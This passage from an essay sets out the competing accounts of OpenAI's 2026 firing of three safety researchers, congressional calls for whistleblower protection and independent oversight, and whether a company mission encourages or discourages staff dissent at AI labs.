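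OpenAI said that the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and called this a "breach of trust". Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, quotes the company as saying the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI also told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving a number of violations. It did not publish the details.

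The researchers give a different account. Korbak says OpenAI told him, only verbally, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Wang says the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting and hadn't removed it when she asked. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. In their joint letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three deny leaking information to a news site about problems with monitoring the company's Astra model.

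Outsiders can't tell which account is right, and both could be partly true, since somebody can break a rule about confidential information while doing useful safety work. Either way, if OpenAI's staff don't know what the three did wrong, they may avoid contact with outside evaluators to be safe. That would weaken the verification that Amodei's whole plan depends on. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that 20 House Democrats asked Altman at the end of October to protect whistleblowers and to keep a pause on OpenAI's models until there was independent oversight.

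### Does a mission make dissent easier?

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that unhappy members of an organisation can leave or complain, and that loyalty makes them more likely to stay and complain. But managers take complaints more seriously when they think the person might leave, so loyalty can produce more criticism while also making that criticism easier to ignore.

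The dismissed researchers write that OpenAI's mission "has been central to our lives", and they defend their conduct as following that mission. When a company says it exists to benefit humanity, its staff can judge it by that standard. Google's employees used "Don't be evil" in the same way.

A mission can also make dissent harder. Staff have more to lose than a salary, and colleagues who think they are saving the world may see criticism as disloyalty. An employee may also stay silent to avoid helping a less careful competitor. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is stronger in AI labs. In the cases so far, employees have found it easy to speak out when their leaders agreed with them, as with the July letter. Those who suffered for it, such as Kokotajlo, had usually opposed their employer directly.

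Job applicants can influence companies with less risk. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies almost always become more interested in that practice. This is his own account, and Mowshowitz worries that some candidates name a practice just to fit in. But giving this feedback takes candidates very little effort, and it affects rivals, which a protest inside one company usually can't do.

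Amodei also writes that if Anthropic ever stopped believing that AI could be built safely, "we would stop". The first evidence that it couldn't would probably reach Anthropic's leaders through their own safety researchers, who would have to be willing to report it.
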